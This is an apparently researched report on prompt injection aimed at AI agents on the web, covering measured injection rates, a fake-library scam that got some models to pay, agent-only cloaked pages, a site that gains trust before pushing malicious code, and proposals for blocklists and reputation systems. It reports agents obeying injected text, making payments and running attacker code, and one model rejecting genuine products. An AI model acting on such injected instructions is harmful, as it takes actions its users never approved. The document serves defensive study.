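|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 | 42 |
| Someone with a listing on the site, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 | 82 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 | 1.6 |

### What a list of hosts would remove

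A blocklist of the 179 hosts in the first row, out of 24.8 million, would have removed about four fifths of the injections. It would have harmed few bystanders, because the sites' operators had written the instructions themselves.

The other 2,344 injections were on 106 hosts that carry other people's legitimate content. The 25 hosts with listings had the most affected pages per host, but blocking a job board to stop one advertisement also blocks every other employer on it. Blocking the 81 hosts with user-written injections would have removed 127 affected pages, fewer than two per host.

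Four fifths is a best case because the list was tested on the same pages used to compile it. A working list would have to include a host before an agent went there. Outside Common Crawl, the injections were also far more scattered across hosts. Khodayari and colleagues searched Censys and Shodan, which find servers by scanning internet addresses, and found about 3,300 more injections on 1,757 hosts. In the combined data, a single formula telling the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely appeared on 1,018 hosts. An operator could block it with one rule matching its wording instead of listing all 1,018 hosts.

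The injections varied much less in wording than in location, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the combined cases. A phrase filter would therefore work well against them, at least until someone reworded them.

Developers can avoid many of these injections without a site list. Site operators had put 5,408 of the injections in the crawl (45%) in HTTP headers. An agent's fetching tool can keep these from the model by not passing on headers, which doesn't require blocking any pages.

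An allowlist of popular sites would have helped too. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common below rank 100,000. But even at some of the higher ranks, injections were more common on the sites of job boards, shops, web hosts and phone companies, which a person might well want an agent to use.

### Seven right blocks and a thousand wrong ones

The 9,676 affected pages are about 8 in every million, roughly a twelfth of the rate assumed in the earlier example of pooled reports from agents.

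Suppose a filter inspects each page, catches 90% of injections and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless pages. In a million pages:

1. About 8 pages carry an injection, and the filter blocks 7 of them.
2. The other 999,992 are harmless, and the filter blocks about 1,000 of those.
3. Only about one block in 140 is therefore correct.

Catching the eighth injection would barely change that ratio. The filter's designer has to reduce the wrong blocks instead:

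| Harmless pages wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks per million pages | Right blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 7 | about 40% |

The last row is achievable, at least on simple files. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 copies of `llms.txt`, which some websites publish to guide language models. According to Search Engine Journal, ten files met the study's strictest test for instructions aimed at the model. Four were genuine, and the other six mostly quoted such instructions to explain them. That is about one false alarm per 100,000 files, although a test this strict may have missed other injections.

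Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition for text aimed at AI systems and found that only 30 sites had sent injection attempts. A looser test that checked only the headers' names would have flagged 910 sites whose headers had nothing to do with AI agents.

The figure of 8 per million is uncertain. Khodayari and colleagues call it a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. The crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login.

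How often an agent meets injections also depends on which pages it visits. An agent that stays on large, well-known sites should meet fewer than the crawler did, while one that follows search results may meet more, because attackers try to get their pages ranked highly. If an agent met injections 100 times as often as the crawler did, the same filter would correctly block about 720 pages per million and still wrongly block about 1,000.

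### How often models obeyed

An injection that reaches a model doesn't necessarily work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
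|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, 8–70 billion | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70 billion or more | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed (GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini) | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text (8% for small models), 1.1% when they received either its HTML or a structured snapshot of it, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Plain text lacks the markup that shows an instruction was hidden from human readers.

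Part of the improvement came from failed runs, because the HTML and the complete responses were often too long for the models. The models returned errors in 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the complete-response runs. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but followed it anyway.

Across 5,200 runs, the models followed the instruction 81 times, or 1.6%. If that rate and the rate of 8 pages per million both held in ordinary browsing, a model would obey an injected instruction about once in 8 million pages. This is only a rough guide, because the test involved summaries and no tools. It suggests that a filter that wrongly blocks a thousand pages per million could harm the average user more than the injections now on the web.

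The average is a poor guide to the success of a deliberate attack, because an attacker can test wording on the target model beforehand and the user's own request can make the attack easier. In October 2026, Andrews put test instructions in HTTP headers and had three Claude models read them in Claude Code. By default, the models noticed the instructions and didn't act on them. But when the user had asked them to do as the site directed, they followed the instructions in seven of nine runs.

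### Publishers who write injections to protect themselves

Many of the people who wrote these instructions weren't trying to rob anyone. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections in their combined data by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows overlap:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |
| Run harmful commands | 157 | 24 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
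| Produce garbage output | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |

A list limited to data theft and harmful commands would need at most 34 entries and cover about 1% of the injections. Adding every site that tries to protect its content or identify bots would bring in well over a thousand more hosts, many of them run by people who simply don't want AI companies to use their work.

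One job advertisement in the data tells AI systems to begin any application they write with "I AM A BOT", so that the employer can identify applicants who used one. A publisher tries to protect its content by telling models to return random numbers and stating that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

There is a good case for treating the second example as abuse, since a user who asked for a summary and received random numbers has a useless answer, whatever the publisher's motive. But publishers have few other ways to object. The usual one is `robots.txt`, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should stay away from, and agents don't consistently respect it. A listing wouldn't deter these publishers much, since many of them want to keep agents away.

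Commercial promotion is harder to classify. Walsh (2026) reports in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Such an injection can bias an answer without stealing anything. If an operator blocklisted the hosts of those companies, agents would also lose access to ordinary product pages there.

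Giving each reason for listing its own code would help here. An agent could refuse to open a site listed for data theft, but read a page listed for a protest and ignore the injected instruction. Email operators tried such codes, but mail servers mostly treated every code as a reason to block. Some agent developers would probably do the same.

### Why old injections don't prove that lists would work

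A list works best against sources that stay in one place, and most of these injections had been in place for months. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained an injection, compared with 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at twelve.

These figures describe authors who had no reason to move to new sites, because no widely used list blocked their existing ones for prompt injection. Early spammers also kept fixed addresses until the RBL got those addresses blocked, and then began sending mail through other people's servers.

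Publishers who want to protect their own work would probably keep the same domain even if an operator listed it, because the instruction is useful to them only on their own site. Someone trying to steal money can buy another domain, as phishers do within hours or days. The persistence figures combine both groups, and the publishers are the much larger one.

A single crawl also over-represents long-lived injections, since it includes a short-lived one only if the crawler visits while it is online. Some injections disappeared sooner than the archive figures suggest. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in ordinary HTML elements were gone, for example because a job listing had closed.

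If lists started penalizing operators, attackers could also move their text into comments and listings on respected sites, which are among the cases a host list handles worst.

### Google's scan and two campaigns for profit

Google published a search of several Common Crawl editions in the same month as Khodayari and colleagues. It looked for familiar prompt injection phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection, which again shows how much a simple phrase filter would block by mistake.

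The genuine cases included pranks, promotion, attempts to deter AI visitors, and guidance that a site's author wanted AI summaries to include. One page contained text meant to lure agents to another page that never stopped loading. Google found few attempts to steal data and described them as unsophisticated, which fits the 13 cases in the other study.

Cases in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Google's findings agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues, but this is weaker support than it looks, because both teams searched the same archive and could have missed the same injections.

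In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler describes two attacks that were clearly meant to make money. Both used sites that the attackers owned.

In the first, the attacker published false documentation for a Python library called `requests-secure-v2` and filled the page with keywords to rank highly in searches. The attacker told agents on the page that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and repeated this in text positioned off the visible page and in JSON-LD, a format for describing websites to search engines. Human visitors saw the same payment options. Zscaler traced ten domains to the attacker through GitHub repositories.

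The second site, `debank.auction`, imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to ignore their earlier instructions and rank the site as the authoritative source for DeBank.

Zscaler tested both pages on 26 models. In the first test, it gave an agent payment tools and no spending limit, and four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second, no model accepted the false DeBank site when Zscaler also supplied the official one. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 called the false one legitimate when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone.

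Nobody has shown that a real user's agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but not in the amount the page requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the sums may have been kept small to avoid fraud alerts and stay under agents' spending limits.

A host list suits these sites because an operator could block all eleven domains without affecting an innocent publisher. But attackers can replace blocked domains quickly. At $3 a payment, an attacker who spends $12 on a domain recovers the cost after four victims and can then move to the next one. The repositories that led to the sites are also hosted on GitHub, which few operators would block.

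The first campaign also shows how a phrase search can undercount injected instructions. Its instructions presented the payment as a routine repair, and an attacker can write such text without the usual phrases about ignoring instructions. An allowlist or a minimum domain age would be more likely to stop the campaign. A relevance test probably wouldn't, because a programmer's agent would be looking for a page about the library.

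### Pages shown only to agents

Both Common Crawl studies depend on a site sending the crawler the same page it sends an agent. *A Whole New World* includes a small test of a site that doesn't. The security company JFrog built an internal site with ordinary programming documentation. When the site detected an agent, it instead served a page that demanded a secret key from the user's computer as proof of identity. JFrog opened the site with the coding tool Cursor, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and the attack worked with all three.

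A site can easily detect many agents because they identify themselves in the user-agent label that software sends with each request. In October 2025 the security company SPLX ran controlled tests in which a site read that label and served altered content to AI crawlers. The Hacker News (2025) called this check trivial. Sites can also detect agents by their network address or by traces left by browser-automation software.

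Andrews found 139 ordinary sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. They may not have changed the page in response. Nobody has measured how many sites send hostile text only to agents. The rate of 8 per million includes these attacks only where the crawler also received the text.

A list operator's crawler would have the same blind spot. Attackers who target agents would also find it easier to hide from the crawler than phishers did, because they can send the harmless page to every visitor that isn't an agent. Phishers' filters had to recognize security crawlers among ordinary visitors.

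*A Whole New World* suggests that agents vary their labels and other recognizable features so they look more like human visitors. This would make the attack harder, but it would prevent honest publishers from identifying agents they don't want. The paper also proposes sending out decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site asks for something it shouldn't. To get the page meant for a particular company's agent, a decoy may have to use the same software and network addresses as that agent, which would require the company's help.

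## 2025–2026: experiments on how agents weigh sources

An agent that answers questions from the open web can't exclude every site without a track record, because too little would be left to read. Its developer can instead admit many sources and weight each one's content by the source's reputation. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate these weights and have measured which sources language models rely on when no weights are supplied.

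### Agreement among the better-ranked pages

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, propose a method for systems that search the web and write an answer from the results. They treat a page's search rank as a sign of its reliability, because search engines have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to fake. The method works as follows:

1. A language model answers the user's question from each page separately. The software drops pages that don't contain an answer.
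2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The software looks for the largest group of pages with no contradiction inside it. For 20 pages, it checks about a million possible groups, which takes milliseconds.
4. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages.
5. The language model writes the final answer from that group alone.

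Suppose the user asks about a shop's return policy. This example follows the pattern of one in the paper, with invented answers:

| Rank | Page | Answer | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 30 days | 4 |
| 2 | Honest | 30 days | 4 |
| 3 | Honest | 30 days, only with a receipt | 4, 5 |
| 4 | Planted | 14 days | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | Planted | 30 days, no receipt needed | 3, 4 |

One of the two largest groups contains pages 1, 2 and 3, and the other contains pages 1, 2 and 5. The software keeps the first group because page 3 ranks above page 5. If the planted page had ranked third and the honest one fifth, the software would have kept the planted page under the same rule.

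Shen and colleagues prove that the method keeps every honest page and no hostile ones if fewer than half the pages are hostile and the second model makes no mistakes. The honest pages all agree, so they form a group containing more than half the pages. Every hostile page contradicts every honest one, so any group that includes a hostile page contains only hostile pages and must be smaller.

They also prove a weaker guarantee for a checker that makes mistakes. It requires that at most a fifth of the pages are hostile and that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. If the checker's error rates also stay below certain limits, the chance that a hostile page gets through falls exponentially as the number of pages grows. With 20 pages, four of them hostile, one setting that meets the conditions allows the checker to miss almost a quarter of the contradictions between honest and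 hostile answers, but it must see false contradictions in fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs. In simulations with a higher false-contradiction rate of 5%, hostile pages still almost never got through until they made up about 30% of the pages.

The assumption that honest pages agree is harder to meet. In the researchers' search results, only 19–31% of pages contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the question set. That is about two or three pages in ten, so three coordinated false pages could match or outnumber them. Honest pages may also disagree when a question has several reasonable answers, such as which laptop to buy.

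The method worked well against a single hostile page among ten. The table gives the share of 100 news questions that two models answered correctly:

| Model | No attack | Hostile page ranked 1st | Hostile page ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with the method | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, with the method | 70% | 68% | 60% |

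For longer lists of results, the software draws random pairs of pages, favouring higher ranks, and applies the agreement test to the answers they produce. In a test with 50 pages, Shen and colleagues found that a hostile page reached the final selection for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 61.4% when it ranked first. Weighting by rank is therefore much less effective against attackers whose pages rank highly, for example because they bought an expired domain that search engines still favour.

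The method protects the model's answers but not its actions, because the model reads every page in step 1, including hostile ones. A developer therefore has to make sure the model can't send email or run code during that step.

### A trust score for each action

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, propose a score that covers actions too. An agent usually keeps the same permissions throughout a task, even after it has read something unreliable. They would instead compare trust with risk before each action:

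*safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action*

Trust in the information is the product of the source's reliability, the model's confidence and the consistency of its conclusions, each scored from 0 to 1. Trust in the plan depends on the tool the agent plans to use and what that tool may return. Risk is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread. The agent acts alone if the margin of trust over risk is high, asks the user if it is moderate, and refuses if it is low.

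In one example from Shi and colleagues, hidden text in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. The source gets 0.1 for reliability and the agent is 0.9 confident that it read the text correctly, so trust in the information is 0.09. Trust in the plan is 0.3 and the risk is 1.0. The margin is 0.09 × 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5. The researchers set these values by hand, so the example illustrates the formula but isn't evidence that the score stops attacks.

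Trust can't exceed 1, so under the formula an action with a risk of 1.0 can't have a margin above 1.0. With a threshold of 1.5, the agent could never make the transfer by itself, however reliable the source.

Shi and colleagues argue that static allowlists can't keep up with the supply of third-party tools. They cite a measurement of more than 34,000 tool endpoints in a single store for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. Reviewing them all would be very hard, but one agent needs only a few. As with websites, a company can keep a short allowlist more easily than the maker of a consumer agent can. Reputation scores would also be hard to use for consumer agents, because a new tool has no record.

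### What models trust when nobody supplies weights

Models already treat some sources as more authoritative than others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical instructions in 36 places that agents read during coding, office work and other tasks. They tested eight models and counted only cases where the agent had read the instruction.

In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction to secretly list every file in the project 86% of the time when it was in the README (a project's introductory document), 61% when it was in a to-do list, 30% when it was in a data file and 19% when it was in a code file. Averaged over seven harmful instructions, the README and the to-do list were 2.6 times as effective as the data and code files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect. A reputation score for the whole project would be the same for all four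 files, although their influence on the model differs greatly.

Instructions were even more effective in a tool's description, where GPT-5.4 followed five of the seven at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason to check third-party tools more carefully than ordinary pages.

In the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67% of the instructions, GPT-5.6 followed 0.6%, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 followed none. The wording of these instructions was fixed, and an attacker can do better by adapting it. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections against GPT-4o and then used it on GPT-5.4. Its injections succeeded in a third of 30 cases where three standard templates never worked.

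An attacker can also influence an agent without giving it any instructions. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether fabricated search results could make an agent recommend an attacker's product. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each under six kinds of attack and once with clean results. The table gives the average success of four of the attacks:

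| What the attacker planted | Success |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page | 0.3% |
| One page that imitated an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cited one another | 37.2% |

Across all six attacks, success ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Flash more closely, using planted pages that appeared to come from independent sources. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two that agreed and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single fake institutional page made little difference. Neither did the planted pages' rank, the signal that Shen and colleagues rely on. The model responded to the number of apparently separate sources, which one attacker can invent, as in a Sybil attack.

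Nobody has tested Shen and colleagues' method on these questions. It might do badly, because honest reviewers often recommend different products. Three planted pages that all name the same product could then form the largest group of pages that don't contradict each other.

A prompt telling the model to examine and compare its sources reduced the attacks' success rate but didn't stop them. The rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Resistance in one setting didn't always carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the attacker's product in only 0.8% of the main cases, but when users asked which add-on to install in an agent, it accepted an invented one in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of them, but in a related test without any attack, it rejected a genuine add-on system in eight of ten cases, so its safety came partly from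 a tendency to reject genuine products too.

### An honest identity and a false claim

A system might do better if it told the model who wrote each passage. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested this with software packages in *Standing, Not Truth*. An agent had to choose between two packages, and the publisher of one had falsely claimed in that package's description that the other was no longer under development. The publisher was genuine and used its own account, so it would pass an identity check.

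The agent chose the wrong package in all 72 cases. It did so in 69 cases when the description carried a valid digital signature, and in all 72 when the system labelled each description as its publisher's own words. The agent repeated that label but still relied on the claim.

Louck and colleagues check whether a publisher has standing to make a claim about a given subject. A publisher can describe its own package but can't say that a competitor's has been discontinued. Software can usually decide this from the registry's ownership records, without checking whether the claim is true. When used to decide which descriptions needed intervention, the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It doesn't stop publishers from lying about their own packages.

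A single reputation score would miss this distinction, because a publisher's good record on its own packages is little evidence about a rival's plans.

### A site that helps first

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's content is false or hostile from the start. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, tested a website that gives an agent correct help and then takes advantage of it. In one case, a company's coding agent has to connect two business systems:

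1. The agent searches the web and finds the attacker's site, which offers a connector.
2. Five pages give correct instructions for installing, configuring and testing it. After each step the agent can confirm on its own machine that the advice worked.
3. The connector delivers all the required data, so the task is complete.
4. A sixth page announces a mandatory compatibility update, with a deadline and a policy number. The agent has no way to verify either.
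5. The agent downloads the update and restarts the system, which runs the attacker's code.

Xu and colleagues built 56 such cases, covering eight kinds of office work and seven kinds of harm, such as leaked data, deleted files and changed payments. They counted a case as a success if the harmful action took effect on the server in either of two attempts:

| Agent and model | Successful attacks | No earlier help | Five helpful steps |
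|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 48 of 56 | 25.0% | 85.7% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 38 of 56 | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus | 34 of 56 | Not tested | 60.7% |

Earlier help from the site made the attack more effective but wasn't enough by itself. Removing only the reference to a policy cut the attack's success rate on Codex from 85.7% to 12.5%, even though the site still gave all five helpful steps. The full wording with no earlier help succeeded more often, at 25.0%.

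The result also doesn't show that the agents had come to trust the site, because an agent that has completed five steps successfully may be more inclined to carry out a sixth, whoever suggests it. Xu and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by having a different site give the last instruction, but they don't report such a test. They describe the behaviour as "trust-like" and don't claim to know what happens inside the model.

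### Why a perfect record doesn't help

A score based on past behaviour can't stop a site's first attack. After five correct answers, the attacker's site and an honest one have identical records, so any formula that uses only those records must score them the same. A threshold of 50 correct answers would delay the attack and require more resources, but a patient attacker would still have the same record as an honest site.

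The attack also takes little extra work, because the attacker writes the helpful pages once and can use them on thousands of agents. Friedman and Resnick's newcomers must earn trust again under every new name, but this attacker can copy the same pages to a new domain. Pooled reports would still protect later visitors if someone noticed the harm and traced it to the site.

A site that has earned trust could also get an action past Shi and colleagues' score if the action is only moderately risky. Suppose a site asks an agent to send a confirmation letter, with a risk of 0.5, and the agent's confidence and trust in the plan are both 0.9. If the site's reliability is 0.1, the margin is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.16. If five correct answers raise its reliability to 0.9, the margin rises to about 1.46. With a threshold of 1.2, which Shi and colleagues use in another example, the agent would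 then send the letter without asking.

#### Letting trust fade

An operator could make evidence count for less as it ages. This would help when a domain changes hands after years of good conduct, but not here, because the site earns and exploits its trust within one task. If a site's score halves every 30 days, it loses about 0.1% in an hour. If it halves every hour, an honest site has almost nothing left the next day.

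#### Limiting what trust permits

A developer can let a good record increase a source's influence on an answer without letting it authorize a sensitive action. Xu and colleagues' own defence follows this principle. Before an action on a list of sensitive operations, the agent makes three checks:

- **Source:** the action comes from the user or a system rule, or the user has explicitly approved it.
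- **Necessity:** the agent can't complete the task safely without it.
- **Authorization:** the company's permission table allows it.

The agent refuses if any check fails, and in the connector case all three fail. With this defence, no attack succeeded on Codex or ZCode, and both agents completed all 56 tasks.

This is a best case, because Xu and colleagues designed every task so that the agent could finish it without the harmful action. The necessity check could reject that action every time without preventing any work. The experiment doesn't measure how often the defence would block a payment or deletion that a task needed. The checks were also instructions in the model's prompt, so they depended on the model to apply them correctly. Software outside the model could enforce the permission table more reliably, but necessity is harder to reduce to a fixed rule.

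#### Checking again before a risky action

The site's earlier advice was correct and its update file may be what the page describes, so a fresh check has to examine the requested action. The agent could look for the supposed policy in the company's records or ask the user. Asking works only if the user can recognize the trick. "Install the required update?" repeats the attacker's claim. "A website you haven't approved wants to run code on your order system" gives the user a better chance of noticing the problem, as long as such questions are rare.

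### What simulated sites can show

Simulations let researchers change one condition and compare the results. Guo and colleagues could move the same sentence from a data file to a README, and Xu and colleagues could change the number of helpful steps while keeping the task the same. Researchers can't control those conditions on the live web, and a test with real victims would be unethical.

The success rates are a poor estimate of the danger to deployed agents. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already placed pages in the search results. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker knew the company's workflow and which features of its system were optional. The experiment's sites were also inside a closed network, so it didn't test whether a blocklist, a check of the domain's age or a browser's own checks would have stopped the agent first.

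In one test on the public web, Xu and colleagues put harmless help pages for all 56 tasks on public domains and let ZCode search through Bing. ZCode found the intended page in 46 cases and followed its advice in 43. An agent could therefore find a site set up for an experiment and follow its advice, at least for specialized questions with few competing pages. The pages contained no harmful final step, so the test doesn't show how often the whole attack would work on the public web.

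Small differences between agents mean little in samples of this size. Only four cases separate ZCode from QwenCode, for example. The rates can also rise or fall quickly when a company updates its model. Attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against GLM-5.1 and 67.9% of the time against the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older model checking more before it acted.

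## 2026: who should run shared reputation data for agents

If someone collects and shares reports of a site's attacks on agents, the site's record can protect later visitors, though it can't stop the first attack. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, uses "trap" for any content built to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. It suggests that reputation systems "could be deployed" on the open web to score each domain on its history of hosting malicious content.

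Franklin and colleagues make the proposal in one sentence of a paper that mainly classifies attacks, and they state in a disclaimer that the paper reflects their personal views. They don't say who would run the system, how it would calculate a score, or how the owner of a low-scoring domain could object.

Franklin and colleagues also leave open what counts as malicious. The traps they describe include hidden commands, which are fairly easy to define, but also emotional or authoritative language that biases an agent's conclusions, such as calling a product "the industry-standard solution". Much ordinary advertising would meet that definition, and they acknowledge that some traps look just like harmless persuasion. A reputation score that covered all their categories would therefore mix security with judgements about how a site argues.

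Evidence would be hard to collect too. The damage may appear long after an agent visits a page, and investigators may struggle to trace the agent's bad output to the page that caused it. Many attacks would go unreported, and some would be blamed on the wrong site.

### Ratings of agents and tools

Two systems described in 2026 already share reputation data, but they rate agents that another agent might hire for part of a task, not web pages. One is ERC-8004, an open registry on Ethereum and other blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flags ratings that appear to come from Sybil attackers, removes them and recalculates the scores. On Ethereum, the median score fell by 15.9 points among agents that offered a service and had some unflagged ratings. Flagged ratings had affected at least 94% of the agents in every quality category, and had inflated scores most for the agents that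 people were most likely to choose.

The other system, described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), did much better, but in a simulation. An agent calls on another agent, sees whether it succeeded, and rates it. Dishonest raters who gave honest agents the lowest score caused almost no false alarms as long as they were a minority. The system also caught 95% of the agents that changed their behaviour partway through. The ERC-8004 results suggest that an open registry can't count on an honest majority, because one person can create many raters.

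Rating websites would be even harder than rating agents. An agent that hires another agent can usually see whether the work got done, but an agent hijacked by a web page may not notice, in which case it can't report the page.

AI developers also vet tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories of approved tools, in effect allowlists, to which users and businesses can add their own. Developers can test tools outside the directory in an isolated environment before giving them real data. The Forum and Franklin and colleagues both suggest a web standard that would let a site declare which of its content is meant for AI. This could help an agent separate a publisher's article from the comments below it, but an attacker could make the same declaration.

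### Five possible operators

Email and browser lists provide precedents for most of the ways to run a shared list for agents.

| Operator | Precedent | Who pays | Where a listed party can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI company, privately | Anthropic's host blocklist for Claude Code | The company | No published route |
| One dominant vendor | Google's Safe Browsing | The vendor | Google Search Console |
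| An independent non-profit | Spamhaus | The non-profit, from whatever funds it can raise | The non-profit |
| Several competing operators | The 700 or more DNSBLs of 2012 | Volunteers, users and, on a few lists, the people listed | Each operator separately |
| A public body | NIST's records of software flaws | Taxpayers | The agency, then possibly a court |

**Private lists** spread the harm from mistakes. Suppose there are ten million honest sites, five AI companies with equal numbers of users, and lists that each wrongly include one honest site in 10,000. With one shared list, 1,000 honest sites lose all their agent visits. With five private lists whose errors are unrelated, about 5,000 sites each lose a fifth. The total loss is the same, but a shop is much more likely to survive losing a fifth of its agent customers than all of them, though it is also less likely to notice the loss. But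 each company sees only the attacks on its own agents, so an attacker can use the same site against all five. If a company's list server goes down, its own agents may stop working, as Claude Code's fetching tool does when it can't reach Anthropic.

**A dominant vendor** can observe more attacks than a smaller one, and the owner of a wrongly listed site has to win only one appeal. But the vendor's mistakes affect all its users, as Google's did when a stray slash marked the whole web as harmful. If Google closed Safe Browsing, browsers would have only their stored lists, which would soon be out of date.

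**A non-profit** with no agent of its own has less reason to favour one AI company. It could still become dominant, as Spamhaus did in email. Money is a bigger problem. Spamhaus gave its list away and still had to deal with e360's lawsuit for five years. A non-profit that runs out of money or volunteers may also shut down in a way that harms its users, as ORDB did.

**Competing lists** limit each mistake to one list's users, who can in principle leave a list with too many mistakes. But few of the mail domains in the HADES study used more than one list. An agent's user is even less likely than a mail administrator to compare lists, so nearly everyone would use the AI company's default. Anyone wrongly listed by several operators also has to find and persuade each one to correct the mistake.

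**A public body** would give a listed site the clearest legal rights, at least in the United States, where the constitution limits what the government may do to publishers. It would probably be slow, and it would depend on public funding. A lapse in federal funding from 31 January to 3 February 2026 gave the US Federal Trade Commission four extra days to rule on a petition. An agency can make up that time later, but a blocklist that stopped for four days would miss whole phishing campaigns. A government could also misuse such a list against its critics, and many of the listed sites would be in other countries.

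The most promising arrangement is probably for a non-profit to collect and check evidence from all the companies, and for each company to decide what to block. Companies would benefit from pooled reports without all having to repeat one organization's mistakes. As with email blocklists, the non-profit and a company could each blame the other for a wrong listing, so each company would have to accept responsibility for its own blocks and hear appeals against them.

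### Judging one's own critics

AI companies have licensing deals or lawsuits with many of the sites they would rate. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and News Corp agreed to license its articles to OpenAI in 2024. If OpenAI's agents stopped reading the Times but kept reading News Corp's papers, outsiders would suspect a commercial motive, even if the cause was a hostile comment on the Times site.

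A fair rule could produce the same pattern, because publishers who object to AI companies' use of their work are the most likely to add protective injections to their pages. An operator that listed every site with an injected instruction would therefore list many of the industry's critics. A yes-or-no answer, like the one Shilkov received from Anthropic's blocklist, would not show whether a site was listed for security or copyright reasons.

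Direct competition also creates conflicts of interest. Google sells advertising to shops and could run agents that choose between those shops. As in the Malwarebytes case, outsiders might never learn why a company flagged a rival.

Independent operators also have conflicts of interest. A non-profit that depends on three large AI companies for funding might hesitate to list a site that belongs to one of them. Charging the listed parties would be worse, because the operator would then profit from its mistakes. An operator could partly address these conflicts by sending any case involving a funder, competitor, licensor or opponent in court to an outside reviewer, though there could be many such cases if those parties are large companies.

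### When competitors use the same list

Sharing a list can also raise antitrust questions, because competitors generally may not agree to boycott someone. The FTC applied this principle to lists of websites in April 2026, when it accused the advertising companies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding on common "brand safety" standards, which determine where advertisements may appear. According to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026), the complaint alleged that they set these standards through two trade associations. Websites that carried what the standards called misinformation risked losing advertising revenue from all three companies.

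UPI reported that the three companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the case didn't produce a ruling on whether they had broken the law. The FTC has since finalized those orders and proposed a similar one for a fourth company, Havas.

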